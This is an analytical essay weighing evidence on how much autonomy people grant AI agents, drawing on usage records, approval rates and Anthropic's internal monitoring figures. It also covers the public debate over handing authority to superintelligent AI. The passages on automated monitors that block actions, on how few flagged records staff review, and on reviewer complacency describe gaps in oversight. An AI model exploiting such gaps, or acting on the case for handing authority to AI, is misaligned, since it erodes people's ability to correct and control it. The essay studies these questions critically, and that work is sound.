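A bank that pays people to check an agent's work and a web team that has stopped checking may be using the same agent, so only records of use can show how much autonomy people grant. Accounts of these records often conflate three possible trends: people using AI for more work, agents running for longer before anyone looks at them, and people making fewer of the decisions. An accounts office could go from one agent to ten and let each run for an hour instead of a minute, while a clerk still approved every payment. Another office might have one agent that pays a single bill a day without anyone's approval. Only the second office has given up authority over its money, even though the first uses far more AI.

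### More use

Growth in use is the easiest of these trends to establish because some of it is public. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 4.5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week.

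According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, the consultancy McKinsey found in November 2025 that 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but only 23 per cent were scaling up a system of agents. No more than 10 per cent were doing so in any single function, such as sales or finance. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the following August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Large firms are evidently adopting agents quickly, but a firm can scale up a system that asks for approval at every step, so these surveys don't show how often agents act without approval.

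AI companies prefer to publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI wrote 90 per cent of the code for most of his company's teams, according to highload.tech's *90% коду в компанії пише штучний інтелект, але він не замінить розробників*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at over 80 per cent for May 2026. Most recently, Anthropic reported in its filing to sell shares to the public that Claude made more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

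| Date | Company | Share written by AI | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | 90% | New code on most teams |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Code merged into the company's software |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code |

Claude's share probably didn't fall and then recover. The figures count different things, so they don't show a trend. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't state how much of the code goes into use without human edits or define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures. A filing is more credible than a remark at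 a conference because a company can face penalties for misleading investors, but the company can still choose a flattering measure. The figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code Claude writes would show little about its autonomy, because a person can decide everything in a text without typing it, as a lawyer does when dictating a letter. Amodei said that when Claude writes 90 per cent of the code, a company usually needs just as many engineers as before, because they write the rest, edit, and direct the models. The filing similarly describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work.

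Anthropic's hiring doesn't suggest that agents have replaced its workforce either. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. But the share of beginners among its new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic was growing and reorganising during those months, so AI may be only part of the reason.

### How long agents run alone

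The most detailed record of unattended work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

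This rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. If so, the length of a turn depends partly on what people choose to allow, which is evidence against the idea that autonomy follows from capability alone. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

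Anthropic thinks that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable because a time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself takes. Short turns also don't necessarily mean that users are giving agents less autonomy than they could handle. Someone who asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake has nothing more to delegate when it finishes ten seconds later. If an agent fails at a task half the time, users may do best to stop it and check its work. Anthropic earns money when customers delegate more, so it has an interest in finding an overhang.

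Later figures on the total hours that agents work don't show how long each one runs. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 study by Anthropic of its own staff. In March the company's agents worked more hours than its people for the first time, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But 48 hours of work could come from six agents that each run for eight hours straight, or from 288 runs of ten minutes each. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that these hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work. The evidence for longer unattended runs is therefore much narrower than the evidence for more use, and comes mainly from the longest turns in one company's programming product over about three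 months.

### How many steps people approve

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action the agent takes. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

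That is plausible, but the approval figures could look like this even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 100 people try the agent, and 20 approve everything automatically from the start. The other 80 are cautious, and 50 of them give up the tool because they dislike it. Of the 50 who remain, 20 approve everything automatically, so the rate has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent only because cautious people left. The most experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic published its comparison on 18 February 2026 and covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Their habits may be a poor guide to what an ordinary office worker will do.

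Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. About 8,000 actions (0.8 per cent), such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on complex ones. Complex tasks can go wrong in more ways, but they also have more steps, so approving each one is less practical.

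Claude classified these actions because Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the data. When the researchers tested the method, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is probably too high. The method may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer checking an agent's contract may have to redo much of the work, so people in other fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

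#### What products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers a wider range of companies, but it describes their products, not how customers use them. It documents 30 prominent agents, based on public information and correspondence with developers, and grades their autonomy from level 1 (lowest) to level 5 (highest) on a scale similar to Feng and colleagues'.

| Type of agent | Level of autonomy |
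|---|---|
| Chat agents | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents, which operate websites for the user | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents while a customer is designing them | 1 to 2 |
| Business agents once in use | 3 to 5 |

The change in business agents shows how human control can move to an earlier stage. A company's staff may decide in detail how an agent should handle complaints, then leave it to handle thousands of them. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 agents or gave them major new abilities to act, and the AI Agent Index finds that autonomy rose over the same period. But the researchers chose widely used agents, and only four of the developers sent them substantive comments. Customers may also use a product with less autonomy than it allows. Claude Code, for example, can run without approval, but by default it requires approval for every action.

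#### Delegating a task and approving the result

Two of Anthropic's earlier figures on delegation measure different things, a share of all Claude use and a share of companies, which may partly explain the apparent rapid rise between them. In February 2025 Anthropic classed 43 per cent of Claude's use as automation, in which the AI performs the task directly, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Seven months later, Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it to do entire pieces of work. People who delegate a whole task may also still check the result, as when a manager asks Claude for a report and reads it before sending it.

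Counting decisions is also difficult because people may intervene less in each session but run more sessions. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times in an average Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At these averages, an engineer who ran 10 sessions a week in August and 20 a week in December would have gone from 54 interventions a week to 66.

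The records therefore support the claim that people approve a smaller share of individual steps, at least in programming. They are much weaker evidence that people decide less about what the work is for, what to spend on it or whether to use the result, because none of these studies counted such decisions.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy more directly in its own research. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no human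 involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of it was at level 5.

The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may exaggerate how much changed, because it depends on a threshold. If every pupil in a class scores between 40 and 49 in an exam with a pass mark of 50, nobody passes, but if they all gain five marks, about half do. Similarly, a modest improvement could move a lot of research from just below level 4 to just above it.

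Anthropic's method also leaves room for error. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model might overrate Claude's contribution, but it might also underrate it, since Claude's known mistake in the study of agents' actions was to overestimate human involvement.

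The index leaves out how often people had to step in. In OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks up to July, people stepped in at least once in over half. Such a task might still count as one that AI "leads", since a supervisor is there to intervene when necessary. So Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research while people corrected much of it.

METR's 11-week review of Anthropic supports this more modest reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people remain in control of research at Anthropic, and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's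 conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

METR's review also shows how far employees' estimates of their own productivity can differ from a company's results. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true. If 55 per cent of the time needed to improve a model went to work that AI made 12 times faster, and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about twice as fast (1/(0.45 + 0.55/12)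 ≈ 2.02).

### Whether human review is the limit

Human review has become the slowest step in producing code at Anthropic, which the company compares to Amdahl's law. In its October study, agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in the spring. According to Inc. Russia, even an employee outside the technical teams would need half her working time to read everything her agents produced.

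If agents never had to wait, they could do up to five times as much (1/0.2) in the same session time. That gives a company a strong reason to reduce the waiting, but much of it may be unrelated to approval. An agent that has finished its work would still have to wait for someone to assign the next task, even if it had permission to act alone. In the February study, when Claude Code stopped by itself, it asked for approval in only 11 per cent of cases, offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent, and requested passwords or other access in 12 per cent. A company could shorten some of these delays by giving clearer instructions at the start.

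Independent studies of programmers also suggest that writing code is no longer the main limit. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposals to change a program) with AI. A colleague usually reviews each one, so twice as many can mean twice as much reviewing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Review may explain part of that gap, as may testing or the difficulty of thinking of something that customers want.

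None of this shows whether the reviews catch enough problems to justify the delay. The best evidence here is Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, which suggests that people often knew something the agent didn't. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted these cases too, and they include only the problems that users noticed. A better test would have experts re-examine a random sample of work, some of it reviewed and some not, and compare the harm done by the mistakes that remained.

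The pressure to review less is strong in any case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. He reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk. It has advised governments against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. This advice serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling agents, but it also matches how its experienced users work.

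Software can do most of the checking of AI agents' work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the billion or so decisions that month. Another system examined the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review. It passed around 50 of the most urgent to staff each week, or roughly one in every one to two million records.

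Employees also see some of their own agents' work, so this isn't the only human check. Even so, a company can truthfully say that every agent is monitored when people directly review very little of what the agents do. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed. And if staff review 50 cases a week because that is all they have time to read, more than 50 may be serious.

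Reviewers may also pay less attention as the agents improve. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia warns that AI can work reliably for months, long enough for the employee in charge to get used to her checks rarely changing anything. When the system fails, her employer still expects her to intervene and take responsibility. Anthropic's records can show whether someone was involved in an agent's action, but not whether a reviewer who raised no objections had read the work carefully.

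## What technologists, experts and the public say, and what their testimony shows

Testimony in essays, interviews, Senate hearings and surveys is the evidence for how much control the people building AI expect to keep in ten years, and whether they think they have a choice. Records of use can't show this because they describe only what companies and their customers have already done.

### The "silent consensus"

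Dean Ball's imaginary company, whose managers give up control, comes from a lecture about his own industry. Ball thinks San Francisco is full of hopeful ideas about technology, such as flying cars and nuclear fusion, but has very few about how institutions will work once AI is extremely capable. In *The Silent Consensus*, the version of the lecture published by OpenAI, he says the most common vision he meets is that human primacy will end, though people whisper this or leave it unsaid. Some imagine machines that care about people and share their wealth with them. Others imagine a few people ruling the rest, or everyone losing influence together.

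Ball rejects all of these outcomes. According to The Harvard Salient, he told his audience that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". He also wrote, in a post reprinted in Dean Ball's newsletter, that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would be worth losing individual autonomy in the long run.

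Someone could agree with all of that and still think the loss is inevitable. Ball's remedies are better evidence that he doesn't, because he would have little reason to propose them if he thought the loss was certain. The Harvard Salient reports that the remedies include tighter limits on the power of AI systems, restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears that a ban would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did to narcotics. The newspaper's critic objects that this would give a monopoly to a few companies, presumably including Ball's employer, and pay them out of taxes.

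Ball used to put more emphasis on how little anyone can steer technology. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, quotes an earlier essay in which he dismissed questions about where "we" want AI to go, because no single mind governs the world. "History does not unfold by show of hands," he wrote. By September 2026, according to Exame, he was calling for governments to end the race and coordinate, arguing that experts could no longer guarantee that the most advanced systems would behave safely, or soon wouldn't be able to. The two positions are compatible. If nobody decides for the whole world, many separate governments and companies have to agree, and the outcome is at most conditionally inevitable.

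Ball infers much of the consensus from what people imply. That makes it hard to check, since an employee who denies holding the view may be keeping quiet about it. He has worked in the White House and a leading laboratory, so he is well placed to hear such talk. He also told Axios that people who hold the view "don't always think it's good", so his consensus includes people who dread the outcome as well as people who welcome it. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff could distinguish the two groups by asking separately how likely they think a handover is and whether they want one.

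### The dispute over handover

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said that "some employees" now broadly agree that people will give authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that people often should, as long as it can be done safely. "Some employees" could mean twenty people or two thousand in a company of more than 5,000. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

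Mills also collected remarks that Amodei had made publicly, which are better evidence of his own views.

| Date | What Amodei said or wrote | What the AI would control |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people | People's incomes |
| November 2024 | AI systems could lead research groups and give orders to people | Work in a laboratory |
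| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | Decisions such as those a driver makes |
| February 2026 | Democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | The use of force |

He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The article also quotes an Anthropic slide from several years ago, made public during litigation, that described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Somebody at Anthropic once put the idea in those words, but the slide is weak evidence of what the company plans now.

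Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Since ancient Greece and Rome, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions than democracy can deliver. He doubts that autocracy delivers them, but thinks people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if it does. He applies the same argument to government by AI.

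He then distinguished governing people from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish. He has mixed views about automating tasks. It would save many lives, but AI that builds the next AI might improve faster than people can control. Society may also want to slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. Researchers may not be able to trust an AI system's work on alignment, and people may prefer to do some things themselves.

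The distinction is close to the one between task autonomy and authority, and it answers part of the criticism, because a person can want software to drive cars without wanting it to write the traffic laws. Two of Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to classify. One describes a machine leading a research group, which means giving orders to people. The other describes an economy in which a machine decides what to reward in people, which governments now do partly through taxes and benefits. He presented that economy as a possibility, so the remark doesn't show that he wants it.

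Delegating tasks to AI one at a time can also add up to delegating government. A city's housing office might let software rank applicants for flats, then propose the ranking rules, and finally draft the budget. Officials would still sign everything, but if they could no longer explain why one family waits longer than another, they would have lost much of their authority without anyone deciding to hand it over.

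Two of Amodei's rivals stated their positions in more general terms, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Wang and Altman were saying what they want, whereas Elon Musk predicted, as he has before, that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Yet he has also backed technology to connect brains with computers so that people keep some advantage.

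Amodei accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The AI Agent Index partly supports him, since it found that many developers' products were becoming more autonomous. But his complaint also applies to his own company, Anthropic, which sells agents that can run for long periods without approval. Its products therefore don't confirm his assurances about democratic control, just as OpenAI's don't confirm Altman's.

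### Whether anyone has another plan

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Amodei's denial as consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. He thought the view that Axios attributed to "top AI executives" came largely from OpenAI. He also pointed out that some decisions will obviously pass to AI, since his own Claude Code session was making decisions as he wrote.

His larger complaint is that, across the industry, "The Plan is No Plan." He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want "handoverism", the policy of planning to let AI take charge, but have nothing better to offer. So they speak vaguely about democracy and hope to work out the rest later with help from wiser machines. Apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

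Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, denies and disavows the silent consensus. The report is second-hand, but if accurate, at least one prominent member of Anthropic's staff rejects the view that Axios's sources described. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who argued with Gwern about tools and agents, also wants people to stay in control. He would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, and keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead that the rest never become able to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this won't work on the present path. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

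The lack of a plan in 2026 is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that no plan is possible. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on any system for controlling nuclear weapons, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. That took 41 years, and nobody knows whether there will be as much time to agree on controls for AI. Mowshowitz's exception also applies here. If people could decide not to build superintelligent AI, a handover to it isn't strictly inevitable.

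Mowshowitz quotes two other people on this pressure. The writer Ruxandra Teslo says that there is a sense of helplessness among AI's creators, and that some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" writes that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. But he thinks that betting on ever more capable machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, so organisations drift towards making that bet whatever their original goal.

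This testimony is good evidence that a single company feels trapped, as each firm does in the prisoner's dilemma. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could free the companies, since someone who hopes a government will stop her presumably believes that it could.

### Inevitability in the Senate

Some of the same executives had already testified to senators, who had the power to stop them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach examined six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes, looking for ideas that the industry promoted and senators adopted. She found three such ideas: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was unavoidable, and that American companies were serving the nation's values by building it. Leach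 counts ten witnesses from the technology industry but gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either just under half or just under two-thirds.

William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because companies and researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send the software around the world instantly. Altman didn't call AI inevitable, but Leach argues that he assumed it was, because he described only two courses for OpenAI and didn't mention the option of not building AI. In his account, OpenAI could release its systems gradually, so that institutions had time to adapt, or it could build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once.

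Leach thinks this way of talking affected what senators considered possible. Her main example is Senator Blumenthal's remark that a pause wasn't going to happen. He went on to compare AI to a gold rush in which "there are no rules" and few law enforcers. But a gold rush lacks rules because no government has yet imposed any, and Blumenthal, as a legislator, could help write them. Although he didn't expect a pause, within two months he and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan that would have required developers of advanced AI to obtain a licence.

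It is also difficult to show that senators got the idea from the witnesses. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, before Dally used the same metaphor at the third, and the phrase had long been a cliché. Leach gives representative quotations and doesn't measure how often each side raised the idea. Senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed a public call for a six-month pause.

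Leach makes a stronger point, that the industry's witnesses contradicted themselves by treating AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stall innovation. Both could be true if strict rules in one country moved the work to another. But then "inevitable" means only that somebody will build AI somewhere, and a senator can still affect what companies do in the United States. The witnesses were also talking about AI in general. Even a senator who was sure AI could not be stopped could vote to require human approval before software denied anyone medical care.

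### Rival views of history

Experts with the same technical knowledge disagree about whether AI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that present evidence can't settle:

1. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
2. How much of the past should a forecaster use, the last ten years or the whole of human history?
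3. Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

To explain the last question, they imagine a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles that only new ideas can overcome. Progress keeps accelerating if innovations come faster than bottlenecks, and stagnates if they come more slowly. Believers in transformation point to the growth of computing power. Sceptics can cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping progress constant would take twice as many researchers after 13 years and eight times as many after 39. The two camps disagree about whether AI can supply those researchers.

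Forecasters have made such predictions for a long time. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Kurzweil assumes that a new technology always takes over when an old one levels off. That may be true of the past, but it is a claim about history, and knowledge of computer science can't prove it.

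Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls the transformation certain must be certain of the answers to all three questions, which takes something closer to faith than to science. Thinking the transformation merely likely requires much less confidence in those answers. A sceptic who is sure that progress will stall also needs confident answers to the same questions. Their argument is a good reason to distrust certainty on either side, but it doesn't help in choosing between a forecast of 30 per cent and one of 70.

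### What the surveys asked

Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he judged that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini object that people who expect such machines are more likely to answer questions about them. In the survey they criticise, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

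In such surveys, experts estimate when AI will match people's abilities, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those estimates can't be used as forecasts of autonomy, because a machine's ability doesn't by itself determine whether it can act without approval. Chess tournaments still ban programs that play better than any person, while the Phalanx gun could fire without approval in 1980, when no machine was close to general intelligence. Without contradicting themselves, an expert could expect AGI in 2035 and a law requiring human approval of medical and military decisions in 2036.

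*The Future of Human Agency* (2023) addresses the question more directly. Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, executives, academics and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI-powered systems to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

Pew calls the exercise a nonscientific canvassing. The respondents weren't a random sample of experts, so the split describes only the people who replied. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points, small enough for the split to suggest a real majority. The respondents also replied between June and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

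The wording is also a problem, because someone might answer no if she expects control to be possible but not easy, or available for some decisions but not most. The 44 per cent include people who only hoped for control, according to Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023). The written answers show that many pessimists weren't worried about machines acting for themselves. One of the most common themes was that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to let individuals control the systems they use.

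In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo predicts that AI systems "will never be truly autonomous", because they will always work for someone other than the user. He expects people to lose control to other people. Anyone who cited a headline that 56 per cent of experts expect humans to lose control as evidence that AI will become autonomous would be counting Saffo in support of a claim he explicitly denies.

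Other respondents disagreed about which decisions people would keep for themselves. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, thought human control should increase with the chance of an error and the harm it would do. He couldn't see anyone fully automating life-and-death medical decisions. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future expected AI to take charge, with less and less human guidance, wherever acting first gives an overwhelming advantage. Older cases of automation broadly support Perrault's view in the cockpit and Cascio's in share trading.

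In Cascio's most common scenario for 2035, people mistakenly think they are in control. They choose freely, but only from a list that software has already narrowed. The information scientist Paul Jones says in his answer to Elon University that people can override a search engine's defaults or ignore a route planner, but mostly don't.

Elon University's successor to the 2023 study, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), reports that experts expect AI to become significantly more influential within ten years and want radical changes to institutions. The question quoted with the essay by Stiennon (2026), a former OpenAI employee, was how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with transformative change in the AI Age". Because this wording presupposes the change, the essays are a poor guide to how many experts think people could prevent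 it. They are more useful for their ideas about how to adapt.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that Americans accepted a role for AI in some areas but wanted more control over its use. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16 per cent expected an improvement. These answers show what people want or fear, but not what they expect to happen to their authority. Someone who tells a pollster she wants more control may then click "approve all", as many experienced users of coding agents do. Her opinion could still matter at an election, where voting for a rule takes no longer than voting against it.

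### How far to trust interested witnesses

People inside AI companies know things that outsiders don't, including what their employers plan to build. When Amodei writes that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, he is describing a judgement he can influence. Insiders are no better placed than outsiders to predict what Congress, courts or customers will do. Their testimony is therefore much better evidence that someone will try to build autonomous systems than that nobody will stop them.

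They also have a commercial interest, because a company that offers agents gains when customers believe that everyone will soon have to use them. Statements in favour of human control, such as Altman's and Wang's, may also serve a commercial purpose. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions, because they fear that it feeds a backlash against the technology. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, had argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

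A speaker's stake in a claim makes her statement less informative, but she may still be right. Pilots' unions had jobs to protect when they opposed reducing cockpit crews, and the European regulator's review then found that nobody could show the change was safe.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a prediction should change a listener's mind when the speaker would probably make it whether or not it were true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI agents will replace most office workers. She hears a chief executive who sells agents say that they will. He would be 90 per cent likely to say so if it were true and 80 per cent likely if it were false, because the prediction is good for his business either way. Her estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

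Suppose that an engineer resigns and gives up valuable shares to say the same thing. Few people would do that, perhaps 30 per cent if the claim were true and 5 per cent if it were false. The listener's estimate should then rise from 50 per cent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. A person can still make a sacrifice for a mistaken belief. Amodei cites his own refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons, after which Anthropic lost its government business as a result.

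Records would be better still. Mowshowitz says that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get regular reports on how much companies have automated their AI development. Regulators would then depend less on what executives choose to tell them.

### How a prediction can help to bring itself about

Testimony about AI can affect the outcome, unlike testimony about an eclipse. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once.

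Fisher and Severini see the same danger in how belief in transformative AI makes governments and companies race to be first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

The strength of the effect depends on the rewards. In the version of the race based on Ball's doubts, a firm gets 3 if both firms keep human approval and 1 if only its rival removes it. It gets 2.5 if it removes approval alone and 2 if both do. Let q be the probability it gives to its rival removing approval. Its average results are then:

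keeping approval: 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q

removing approval: 2.5(1 − q) + 2q = 2.5 − 0.5q

| Chance that the rival removes approval | Result of keeping it | Result of removing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.4 | Keep |
| 33⅓% | 2.33 | 2.33 | Either |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.25 | Remove |

The firm removes approval when q passes one third. Confident speeches claiming that human oversight will inevitably end could raise its estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, and it would then remove approval even though the technology had not changed. Its rival, having heard the same speeches, would do the same. Each would end up with 2 instead of 3, and the speakers' prediction would appear to have been correct.

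In the original prisoner's dilemma, where a firm that moves alone gets 4, beliefs make no difference. Removing approval leaves a firm 1 point better off whatever its rival does, so the firms would race even if nobody had called the outcome inevitable. Critics who blame the rhetoric of inevitability for the race are therefore assuming that the rewards for moving alone are modest. If the rewards are large, changing how people talk will achieve little unless the rewards change too.

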